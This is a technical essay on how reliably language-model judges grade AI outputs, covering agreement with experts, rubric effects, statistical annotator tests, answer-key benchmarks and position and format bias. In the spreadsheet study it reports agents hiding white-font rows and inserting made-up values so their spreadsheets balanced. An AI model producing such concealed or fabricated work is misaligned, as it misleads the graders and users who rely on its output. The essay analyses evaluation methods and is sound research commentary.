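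The third comparison comes from *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), in which an automated pipeline turned research ideas into experiments and written reports. The researchers needed a judge to pick the better of two reports, and they checked it against people with a graduate degree and a background in computer science or AI.

| Task | Judge | Sample | Judge and humans | Humans among themselves |
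|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal answers | Qwen3.6-27B | 50 questions, 6 models, 3 experts | 79.36% agreement, kappa 0.589 | not given |
| Financial spreadsheets | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 tasks, 2 or 3 graders per spreadsheet | correlation 0.627 | correlation 0.986 |
| Research reports | GPT-5.5 | 10 pairs, 5 experts per pair | 68% agreement | 58% agreement |

The judge looks better than a second expert on research reports and much worse than a second grader on spreadsheets. We can't make this comparison for the legal answers because the paper's reliability section reports how often the experts agreed with the judge, but not how often they agreed with each other. Agreement of 79% with the judge would be excellent if the experts agreed with each other 80% of the time, but disappointing if they did so 95% of the time.

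Chen and colleagues also compared rankings. The judge and the legal experts put about 90% of model pairs in the same order. When three other language models served as judges, they matched the first judge's order on about 99% of pairs. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the comparison with experts covers only six models, while the comparison between judges covers 18, some of them very weak and easy to place. Chen and colleagues take the agreement between judges as a sign that the benchmark measures real differences rather than one judge's preferences. That may be right, but judges that share the same mistakes would also produce nearly identical rankings.

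The spreadsheet judge consistently scored the agents' work too high. Human graders gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 an average of 70.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 61.8% on the ten tasks they graded. The judge gave them 87.5% and 83.0% on all 25 tasks in the benchmark. The sets of tasks differ, so the gap is only approximate. The human graders gave spreadsheets made by human professionals 77.2%. Anyone who compared that score with the judge's 87.5% would think that GPT-5.4 had overtaken the professionals, but the human graders scored it 6 points lower.

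Some of the flaws that the human graders found were well hidden. One agent had built about 88 unlabelled rows in white font to imitate what a single built-in table function does. Other spreadsheets balanced only because the agent had inserted made-up values. The judge had tools for reading Excel files and searching company filings, so a lack of access probably doesn't explain why it graded so leniently.

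The graders' correlation of 0.986 also calls for caution, because they used the same rubric and the supervising analyst guided them and verified their scorecards, which would bring their scores closer together. The judge's correlation of 0.627 is uncertain because the sample was small. If it covers the 20 spreadsheets made by agents, a rough 95% interval is 0.26 to 0.84. If the true correlation is 0.627, the formula for prediction-powered inference implies a gain of about 1.65, so ten expert grades plus unlimited verdicts from this judge would be as informative as 16 or 17 expert grades.

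### What a rubric changes

Krumdick and colleagues also replaced their judge's detailed rubric, written by a finance professional, with a short 0 to 100 scoring guide written by someone with no financial expertise. The judge's correlation with human scores fell from 0.627 to 0.204.

Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) found a smaller improvement from using a rubric in *iRULER*, a system that gives people feedback on their writing. Two English tutors, with five and eight years of experience in scoring essays, served as the experts. Agreement between the judge's total scores and the tutors' was 0.88 with a rubric and 0.76 without, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size.

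Rubrics help because an expert has already done much of the judging. One question in the legal benchmark concerns three creditors with claims on the same car. B has a registered mortgage on it, C received it later as security for another debt, and D repaired it and is keeping it until someone pays the bill. The rubric gives 10 points for saying that D gets paid first, B second and C third. It gives 8 points for explaining that D's right comes from statute and therefore goes first, and 8 for explaining that B's mortgage predates C's claim. The example answer met these criteria and scored 26, but got no points for the Civil Code articles it failed to cite. A judge can check all this without knowing Chinese property law.

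Writing the reference answers and rubrics cost far more than applying the rubrics. Experts received about $154,000 to write them for 872 questions, 649 of which made it into the benchmark. Three experts later applied the finished rubrics to six models' answers to 50 questions, for about $221 in total.

High agreement on a rubric therefore shows only that the judge and the experts read the criteria the same way. If the rubric omits an important legal risk, both will ignore it and still agree. Rubrics can also lose information that experts use when they compare whole answers, which may be why the attorneys in the review of legal grading did better when comparing pairs of answers.

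Agreement on a total can also hide disagreement about its parts. The writing tutors' agreement with each other was at least 0.80 on every criterion and 0.96 on the total. (This is Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, which works for any number of raters.) The judge's weighted kappa with the tutors was much lower on the individual criteria than on the total:

| | Two tutors (alpha) | Judge and tutors (weighted kappa) |
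|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Organisation | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Vocabulary | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Language use | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Total | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The two statistics are not identical, so the columns are only roughly comparable. The total probably does better because a content mark that is too high and a vocabulary mark that is too low cancel when added. The judge did worst on content and best on language use, which is perhaps the criterion with the clearest rules. A teacher could use this judge to find the weakest essays in a class, but should be more careful about using it to tell a student that their content is the problem.

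### When experts disagree with each other

When judging research reports, GPT-5.5 agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. Artiles and colleagues recruited 50 people online and assigned each person one of ten pairs of reports, so five people judged each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time and with the majority of the five on 8 of the 10 pairs. Artiles and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 follows the expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does. They then used it for 224 comparisons to find out which method had produced the best ideas.

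This conclusion is uncertain because it rests on only ten pairs. The 95% interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the 58% agreement between experts. A judge choosing at random would match the majority on at least 8 of 10 pairs about 5% of the time. The majority votes are also uncertain. In the simple model above, 58% agreement means an expert follows the consensus 70% of the time, and a majority of five such experts would still differ from the consensus on about one pair in six.

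A larger sample would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't solve the deeper problem, which is that the consensus may be wrong. Assume that the two percentages are exact. Experts then follow the consensus on 70% of pairs and the judge follows it on 95%. Whether the judge is any good depends on how often the consensus picks the better report:

| | Agreement with an expert | Correct if the consensus is always right | Correct if the consensus is right 60% of the time |
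|---|---|---|---|
| An expert | 58% | 70% | 54% |
| The judge | 68% | 95% | 59% |

The judge is nearly perfect in one case and little better than chance in the other. If the consensus were right only 40% of the time, the judge would be correct on 41% of pairs, fewer than an expert's 46%, despite its high agreement with the experts. The agreement figures are the same in all three cases.

Even a judge that always picked the better report could fail this comparison. If the consensus is right 60% of the time, such a judge would agree with an individual expert on only 54% of pairs. Experts agree with each other on 58%, so the judge would look worse than another expert, and researchers would probably reject it. When experts agree this rarely, we can't tell whether a judge is better than they are from whether it scores above or below 58%.

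Settling the matter requires outside evidence. Artiles and colleagues say that the strongest check on their ideas would be to see whether those ideas become productive lines of research, but that this takes years.

### How people can agree and still be wrong

A consensus can be wrong if the same irrelevant feature sways most people. An answer's position can be such a feature. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research that found position bias in people, including in how they answer multiple-choice questions. If all the raters see two answers in the same order, this bias can push them toward the same one.

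A confident explanation may also sway people. When raters in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. The raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better, and its reasoning may well have identified mistakes the raters had missed. But fluent reasoning for the wrong answer might also have persuaded some raters. Showing raters equally polished arguments for both sides would test this. In either case, raters who have read the judge's reasoning no longer provide an independent check on the judge.

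There is also some indirect evidence about style. Training on only about 3,000 good conversations raised a small LLaMA model's MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on the MMLU knowledge test rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the training taught the model a style that GPT-4 prefers, and that people approximately share this preference. Part of the gain must be real, since a chatbot that answers the question is more useful than one that rambles. GPT-4 also gave the scores, so the claim about people is inferred from GPT-4's agreement with them.

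These biases matter here because developers often train chat models on human preferences, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is why such models agree with people so well. If the people who supplied the preferences liked long, confident or neatly formatted answers, training may have led a judge to score such answers higher too. The judge and the human raters would then make the same mistakes, which would raise their agreement. Mistakes from fatigue or from misreading the guidelines, however, vary from person to person, so they tend to lower agreement among humans and make a consistent judge look better by comparison.

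### The alternative annotator test

Even if we accept human labels as the standard, "about as good as another person" is vague. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replaced it with a statistical test that gives a yes or no. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items. Suppose that three doctors have labelled 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. The test then works like this:

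1. Set one doctor aside, say Dr Adams. For each answer, work out what share of the other doctors gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as Dr Adams.
2. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of answers on which the judge matches the other doctors at least as well as Dr Adams does, and $\rho^h$, the share on which she matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count towards both.
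3. Choose a margin $\varepsilon$ that favours the judge, because a judge is cheaper than a doctor. Then use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$. If so, the judge beats Dr Adams.
4. Do the same for the other two doctors, with stricter significance thresholds to allow for the repeated testing.
5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the doctors.

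Suppose the judge and Dr Adams tie on 72 of 100 answers, the judge does better on 16 and she does better on 12. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.88 and $\rho^h$ is 0.84. The judge beats her with a margin of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.005) but not without a margin (p ≈ 0.23). The result can therefore depend on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to give up to save money.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and technique passed. So good judges often exist, but a team that picks one model and one prompt can't be sure it has found one.

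The test assumes that no true labels are available, so it can only compare the judge with the people. A worthless judge can therefore pass if the doctors' labels are worthless too. Suppose the three doctors and the judge all choose their labels by tossing coins. On average, the judge and the doctor set aside will tie on 75 of the 100 answers, and each will do better on 12 or 13. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value against each doctor is about 0.025, which is just low enough for the judge to beat all three.

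*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a new version by the same three researchers and others, drops the requirement that the same people label every item, which 11 of its 20 datasets did not meet. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and picks, for instance, three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's label and calculates how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. The judge passes if alpha falls no more than a set margin below the all-human figure in at least 95% of the samples. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may grow by a tenth, so an all-human alpha of 0.60 may fall to 0.56.

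Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. When each judge used the best of five prompting techniques, they passed in 95, or 47%. The results depended mainly on the dataset, so a judge that passes on one task may well fail on another. About 100 items were often enough to tell whether a judge would pass. In many of the successful cases, alpha rose when the judge's label replaced a human one, which means that the judge was closer to the human consensus than a typical person was.

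Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if alpha among the people is at least 0.2, because below that their judgments share too little signal for the judge to preserve. The research reports seem to fall short, since 58% agreement corresponds to an alpha of about 0.16 if both verdicts are equally common.

### Replacing one person or all of them

Both tests measure whether a judge can replace one annotator. Developers usually want it to replace all of them, which is harder. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. A judge that is right 80% of the time is as good as any one of them, but replacing all three with it lowers accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Asking the judge three times won't help if it repeats its mistakes.

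Omar and colleagues also warn that a judge can pass their test while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, because the test compares it with a typical member of the pool. They suggest running the test separately within each group if the groups are large enough. This could matter for questions such as whether a message is offensive, where the people with the most relevant experience may be few.

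The direction of the judge's mistakes also matters, but the original test only measures how often the judge matches the other doctors. Calling an unsafe answer safe lowers the judge's score as much as calling a safe answer unsafe. If Dr Adams is a little too strict and her colleague a little too lenient, a hospital that employs both gets a standard somewhere in between. But a judge that is too lenient, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was with the spreadsheets, is too lenient on every item it grades.

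## Tests against answers that can be checked

In mathematics, programming and factual questions, a proof, a set of tests or an answer key can establish the correct verdict before any judge gives one. Researchers can then measure how often a judge is wrong, and in which direction, instead of only how often it disagrees with people. This is harder with a research report, because when a judge and an expert disagree about one, it is hard to tell which of them is wrong.

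These tests are also relevant to the exception to the factor-of-two limit, which is tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. On such tasks, a judge could grade work it could not have done itself. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check the answer.

The answer in this example is easy to check because it includes the two factors. If someone just claims that 8,051 is prime, checking the claim means looking for factors, which is the original problem. Many chatbot answers are more like that claim. For example, a judge that sees only a total for the bookshop order has to add up the prices itself.

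### Judging and solving the same questions

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two skills directly. It used hard questions with known answers from exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. They then paired right answers with wrong ones, which gave 350 pairs. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, differences in style give a judge little help.

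The judge sees each pair in both orders. It gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. The 50% that Tan and colleagues give as the score for random guessing applies only to a judge whose guesses ignore the order, such as one that always prefers the longer answer. A judge that guesses at random separately in each order would score 25%, and one that always picks the first answer would score 0. A judge can therefore have some skill and still score near 50%. For example, one that was right 71% of the time in each order, independently, would score about 50%.

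GPT-4o scored 51% with a simple prompt and 57% with a prompt that told it to write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% with the second prompt. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 73%, OpenAI's o1-preview 75%, and o3-mini 81% at its highest effort setting. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't measure the best judges of 2026.

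Tan and colleagues also had four of the models solve the questions themselves:

| | Mathematics: solved | Mathematics: judged | Coding: solved | Coding: judged | All: solved | All: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% | 55% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% | 65% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 70% | 67% | 50% | 58% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% | 40% | 47% |

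(The paper seems to have swapped Llama's solving scores for mathematics and reasoning, because the printed percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of questions. The table above corrects this.)

Overall, the models judged answers about as well as they solved the problems themselves. In mathematics they all judged better than they solved, though Llama by only one question, and in coding they all judged worse. One likely reason for the coding result is that a judge has to find a subtle bug in someone else's program without running it, while a solver can write the program in whatever way is easiest. There were only 42 coding pairs, and o3-mini at high effort judged all of them correctly, so the weakness in coding was not permanent.

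A judge and a solver with equal percentages may also differ in skill. A judge that guesses at random still scores 25%, while guessing gains a solver very little, especially in programming. But a judge has to be right with the answers in both orders, and a solver only has to be right once.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence that a model's ability to judge answers depends on its ability to solve the questions. The researchers made 270 new pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude's score as a judge fell from 64% to 45%. The new pairs were probably harder, since GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on them than on pairs made from its own answers (54% against 57%). But Claude's score dropped much more, and the new pairs came from questions that Claude sometimes got wrong.

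Small reward models look like an exception. One built from Llama 3.1 8B scored 62%, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 41% as a judge. Tan and colleagues conclude that a weak model can be trained into a specialised evaluator of a stronger one. But some of the gap may come from the scoring rule. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the result, and guessing would score 50%. Llama would score 41% if it were right 64% of the time in each order, independently, since 0.64 × 0.64 is about 0.41. In coding, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing.

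### What a correct reference answer changes

Those comparisons are mostly between averages. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a judge could answer the particular question it was grading. Six models each answered 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Forty of the questions were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and experts wrote the other 160 about business and finance. Three analysts with degrees in a financial field marked each response against a human-written solution. The researchers dropped the roughly 13% of cases in which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

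Five of the models then served as judges. In the pairwise task, they had to choose between a right and a wrong response. They did this without a reference answer, with one they had written themselves, and with the human-written one. Here is Cohen's kappa between three of the judges and the analysts:

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference answer | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
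| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

If chance agreement is 50%, GPT-4o chose correctly in about 89% of pairs when it could answer the question and 65% when it could not. An overall accuracy figure can hide this difference. A judge with these rates would be right 87% of the time on a benchmark where it can answer 90% of the questions, but only 77% on one where it can answer half. Benchmarks for new frontier models tend to use harder questions, because easy ones no longer separate the models.

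The last column shows that, on the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, a human-written reference answer raised its kappa from 0.30 to 0.83, although the responses were the same. Confusing responses to hard questions are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for its poor grading. It could follow the responses well enough but lacked the right answer. Using its own wrong answer as the reference lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16.

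Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to have the judge write its own reference answer, but that answer can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One of them gives the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3, because GPT-4 dropped a minus sign.

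A model can write the reference answer, as long as the answer is correct. Judges did about as well with GPT-4o's reference answers that people had verified as with answers written by people. Incorrect reference answers led judges to reject correct responses, and sometimes did more harm than completely unrelated text. Krumdick and colleagues therefore recommend that people at least verify reference answers, which takes less work than writing them.

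The analysts and the judges worked from the same human-written solutions, so an error in a solution could have misled both and raised their agreement. Each new solution was verified at least twice, so this is a small concern for most calculations. The judges are all from 2024, and newer models can answer more of these questions, but the problem is likely to return on any test that is hard for them.

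### Mistakes that judges let through

Judges can also fail when the task is fairly easy and most of the work is good. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from the National University of Singapore, used 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote comments to help the students fix their programs, and the same 14 then judged whether each comment was valid. Experts labelled the comments from six of the models. Their labels served as the correct answers, and although they are human verdicts rather than test results, they are close to objective in this task. For instance, a comment about a variable that the program doesn't contain is wrong no matter who labels it.

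Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. It is easy to miss because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that accepted every comment would have agreed with the experts about 92.5% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid comments, more than any other judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, fewer than any other. Jain and colleagues compared the judges' results with their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, which depend on how often users prefer a model's answers to other models' answers. Some highly rated models were poor at catching invalid comments. This isn't very surprising, since people can like a model's answers even if it rarely detects mistakes in someone else's.

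A judge that catches more mistakes can still give a less accurate score. By the formula in the theory section, a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones would give a model with 93% valid comments a score of about 95%, and a model with 50% valid comments about 86%. Gemini 2.5 Pro would give them about 81% and 65%. Gemini's score for the better model is 12 points too low, but it separates the two models by 16 points, compared with 9 for the first judge.

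The largest error by any single judge in the study was also an overly strict score. The judge gave Alibaba's Qwen Coder Plus 75.2%, when 92.8% of that model's comments were valid.

On other coding tasks, strictness may be the main problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that judges systematically reject correct programs when they check whether code meets its requirements. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) gives some reasons for such mistakes. A judge may object to a function from the standard Java library because its definition isn't in the prompt, or mark a program down for something other than correctness. A developer therefore can't just lower every score by a few points on the assumption that the judge is too lenient.

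### Voting and the regression correction

Jain and colleagues first tried to fix the scores by combining the verdicts of all 14 judges. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past every judge, so this couldn't catch every mistake. With a simple majority vote, the largest score error among the six labelled models was 14.8 points. Much of that error came from missing or badly formatted verdicts, and repairing these reduced it to 4.8 points. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8.

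This veto still caught only 31% of the invalid comments. It wrongly passed about 5% of all comments and wrongly rejected about 4%, and its scores were accurate because these mistakes nearly cancelled. With the same error rates on valid and invalid comments, a model with only half its comments valid would get a score 32 points too high. The researchers also needed the experts' labels to find that four was the best number of objections.

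They then built a correction that estimates all the judges' error rates together. It applies the theory section's formula for a judge's score to every pair of model and judge. With 14 models and 14 judges, there are 196 observed scores and only 42 unknowns, namely each model's true score and each judge's two error rates. The method searches for the values that best reproduce the observed scores. But the scores alone can't determine these values, because good models with strict judges can produce the same scores as worse models with lenient judges. The method therefore also uses the experts' labels, and penalises values that depart from the true scores and error rates measured on the labelled models.

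Without any labelled models, the method's largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model, it was about as accurate as the best voting rule, and with labels for five, the error fell to 1.2 points, the study's headline result. Calibrating on five of the six labelled models leaves only one for testing, so 1.2 is the average error over the six possible choices of test model. The veto's 2.8 is held to a harder standard because it is the largest error among six models.

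The six models also had very similar true scores, with five between 92.8% and 95.4% and the sixth at 86.5%. Guessing each model's score from the average of the other five, without using the judges, would give an average error of 2.3 points. The judges' verdicts roughly halved that error to 1.2 points, which is useful but less impressive than 1.2 looks on its own. None of the six models was weak, so the study doesn't show how well the correction would work for a weak one. The method also assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every model, and Fiedler found that this assumption can be badly wrong.

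### Where the correct labels come from

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made guessing less rewarding by giving the evaluator one right answer and three wrong ones, so chance is 25%. (One of the six subjects, on questions with several right answers, uses a different format.) They designed the benchmark's 1,865 cases for reward models but also tested language model judges. The paper reports these scores for the best reward model and two of the judges:

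| Evaluator | Average | Mathematics | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.1% | 77.6% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 89.8% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5% | 74.9% | 41.9% |

These scores are from 2025, but the benchmark was still in use in 2026. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, tested judges on the five subjects whose questions have a single right answer.

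The results in the last column suggest that a judge can't rely on checking being easy. One of the instructions is to answer without using the letter u. A short program can check this perfectly, but Claude Opus 4 chose the right answer in only 42% of such cases. For instructions like these, the program should be the reference.

Malik and colleagues did use programs to label the answers in that subject. For mathematics, they took a majority vote over models' answers and then verified every example by hand. The labels for factual questions are less independent, because two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate and people only spot-checked the results. A judge that makes the same mistakes as those two models would be scored as correct.

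A good score on a fixed set of answers may also be a poor guide to how well an evaluator works in training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to each question, and the quality of their picks correlated closely with their benchmark scores (0.87). They then used 17 reward models to train a chatbot. Those with benchmark scores from about 50% to 69% gave similar results, and some of the top scorers did worse because they came from a different model lineage than the chatbot.

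All these tests also leave out much of the work people use judges for. *ProfBench*, a benchmark of professional tasks, points out that the difficulty of verifying answers often limits evaluation to mathematics, programming and short questions. Professional work also involves reading long documents and writing reports about them. Two reports can both be factually correct while one gives a much better account of which risks matter to the client. A judge that can find an arithmetic error may not be able to tell which report is better. Even without a correct answer, researchers can test the judge indirectly, for instance by swapping the order of two reports and checking whether the verdict changes.

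## Experiments on the order, length and format of answers

To test a judge for bias, researchers change one feature of a pair of answers that should not affect the verdict, such as the order, length or headings, while keeping the content the same. Then they count how often the verdict changes. When it does, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong, even if nobody knows which.

These experiments are easy to run because they need no true labels. But passing one is only weak evidence that a judge is good, since a judge that called every pair a tie would pass them all.

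### The swap test

In a swap test, the judge sees each pair of answers twice, the second time in reverse order. Suppose it sees 100 pairs of equally good answers and picks the first answer 60 times. A model whose answers always come first then wins 60% of its comparisons with an equally good rival. If the judge sees every pair in both orders, the model wins 60% of the time when its answer comes first and 40% when it comes second, which averages to the correct 50%.

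The average is now right, but many of the individual verdicts are still unreliable. The two verdicts on a pair contradict each other whenever the judge picks the first answer in both orders, or the second in both. With 60 first-place picks in each order, this can happen on 20 to 100 of the 100 pairs. If the judge's choices in the two orders are independent, it happens on about 52 (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). That may not matter to someone comparing two models over thousands of questions, but it matters a lot to someone who uses each verdict to decide which of two answers goes into a training set.

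When the verdicts come in degrees, a little algebra separates the judge's preference from its bias. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) codes "A much better" as +2, "A slightly better" as +1, a tie as 0, and the verdicts for B as −1 and −2. A preference $q$ for an answer moves with that answer when it changes places, but a bias $b$ towards the first place stays where it is:

$$v_1 = q + b, \qquad v_2 = -q + b,$$

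so $q = (v_1 - v_2)/2$ and $b = (v_1 + v_2)/2$. Suppose a judge calls answer X slightly better when X comes first (+1), and then calls answer Y much better when Y comes first (+2). This gives $q = -0.5$ and $b = 1.5$, a weak preference for Y and a much stronger one for whatever comes first. The method assumes that the five verdicts are evenly spaced, and it can go wrong near the ends of the scale, where a judge has no way to express a stronger preference.

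Order can matter even when the judge sees only one answer. A judge that scores an answer with a rubric is in effect answering a multiple-choice question whose options are the possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that six judges, tested on four datasets, favoured scores listed in certain positions, and that these positions differed between judges. The order of the criteria also affected the scores.

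### Early results, and why close pairs flip most

Wang and colleagues made position bias widely known in 2023 with *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. With ChatGPT as the judge, they could make Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions by choosing the order of the answers. Shi and colleagues later studied many judges and tasks, and found that order has far more influence when the two answers are close in quality. Researchers now often report how stable the verdicts are when the answers are swapped and how strongly the judge favours one position. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls these measures position consistency and preference fairness.

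In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) confirmed the effect of closeness on texts that people had already rated. They used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays with human grades. Six small models judged pairs of these texts in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs that were furthest apart in the teachers' ranking, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 46% and 9%.

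Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. They use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text a strength $\theta$ and turns the gap between two strengths, $\Delta = \theta_i - \theta_j$, into a probability that text $i$ wins:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}.$$

With a gap of 0.1, the stronger text wins 52% of the time, so either verdict is almost equally likely. With a gap of 3, it wins 95% of the time, and a verdict for the weaker text is strong evidence of a mistake. Reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by exactly the size of the gap, $|\Delta|$, so it makes little difference for close pairs.

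The data fit this argument. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of all pairs, yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' at 0.68. GPT-5.4 nano kept its verdict on 78%, but its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.69. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, the quality of the ranking correlated strongly with consistency on the far pairs (0.90) and less strongly with consistency on all pairs (0.56). With only 12 data points, the weaker correlation was not statistically significant.

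But the argument depends on showing each pair in both orders. If one model's answer always comes first, the flips all help the same model and don't average out. The argument also applies best to texts of very different quality. Brocai and Becker say that close pairs matter more for leaderboards of frontier models, where most of the interesting comparisons are close.

### Why estimates of position bias differ so much

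Soumik concluded in *Judging the Judges* (2026) that position bias had become negligible. (The 2024 paper on kappa with the same short title is a different one.) Soumik tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B as judges. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second. It never exceeded 0.04 in either direction, which is two pairs out of 50.

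However, the two answers in each of these 50 pairs were identical and the judge could call a tie, so it could score zero just by detecting that the texts matched. This doesn't show how it judges two different answers of about equal quality. Soumik's results on 400 pairs from MT-Bench give some indication. GPT-4o called 4% of these pairs a tie when it was shown them in one order. The share rose to 21% when Soumik also counted a tie wherever the two orders gave different verdicts, so the verdict must have changed on at least 17% of the pairs. The same calculation gives lower bounds of 8% to 13% for the other four judges.

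Some of those changes may have nothing to do with order, because a judge can also change its verdict when it receives exactly the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract these chance changes:

$$\text{excess} = \text{share changed after the swap} - \text{share changed on a repeat}.$$

For example, Qwen3.8-27B changed 15% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped and 9% when the comparison was repeated unchanged, an excess of 6 points. Five LLM judges from 2026 had an excess of 1 to 6 points on 439 pairs of chatbot answers. On the same pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an excess of 37 points and GPT-4o had 21. This is the best evidence that newer models are less sensitive to order, because the prompts and the measure were the same for all the judges.

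Other recent figures are much higher. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot answers that contained advertising. When the order of the answers was swapped, the judges changed their verdicts 31% of the time on average, and the most stable judge did so 24% of the time. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o mini chose the same position before and after the texts were swapped for 79% of the pairs in one set of long texts.

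| Source | Answers compared | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soumik | Identical texts | Lean towards one place, ties allowed | at most 0.04 |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Chatbot answers, one labelled better | Changed verdicts minus changes on a repeat | 1 to 6 points (2026 judges) |
| Brocai and Becker | School texts | Changed verdicts | 16% to 78% |
| *LLMAdBench* | Answers with advertising | Changed verdicts, including to or from a tie | 31% on average |
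| *Long-Form Output Evaluation* | Long texts | Same place chosen twice | 79% (GPT-4o mini) |

These figures don't contradict each other, because the judges, the closeness of the pairs and the measures all differ. A judge can constantly change its verdict when the order is swapped and still show no overall preference for either position, as long as half the changes favour each one. Some judges can call a tie on close pairs, while others have to choose. Small or older models tend to do worse, although a model's age isn't a reliable guide. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three judges compared news summaries from SummEval. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs, and on 794 of them it picked whichever summary came second in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on only 142 pairs.

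Even the direction of the bias can change with the task. When swapping the order of two school texts changed GPT-5.4 mini's verdict, the model had picked the text shown first both times in 97% of cases. On the student essays, it had done so in only 3%. Using the bias measured on one task to correct the results on the other would have increased the error.

### Format and length

Format bias is harder to remove than position bias. Judging each pair of answers in both orders cancels position bias because each answer appears once in each position, but the headings and bullet points in an answer don't change with the order. A judge biased towards this formatting will favour the same model in both orders.

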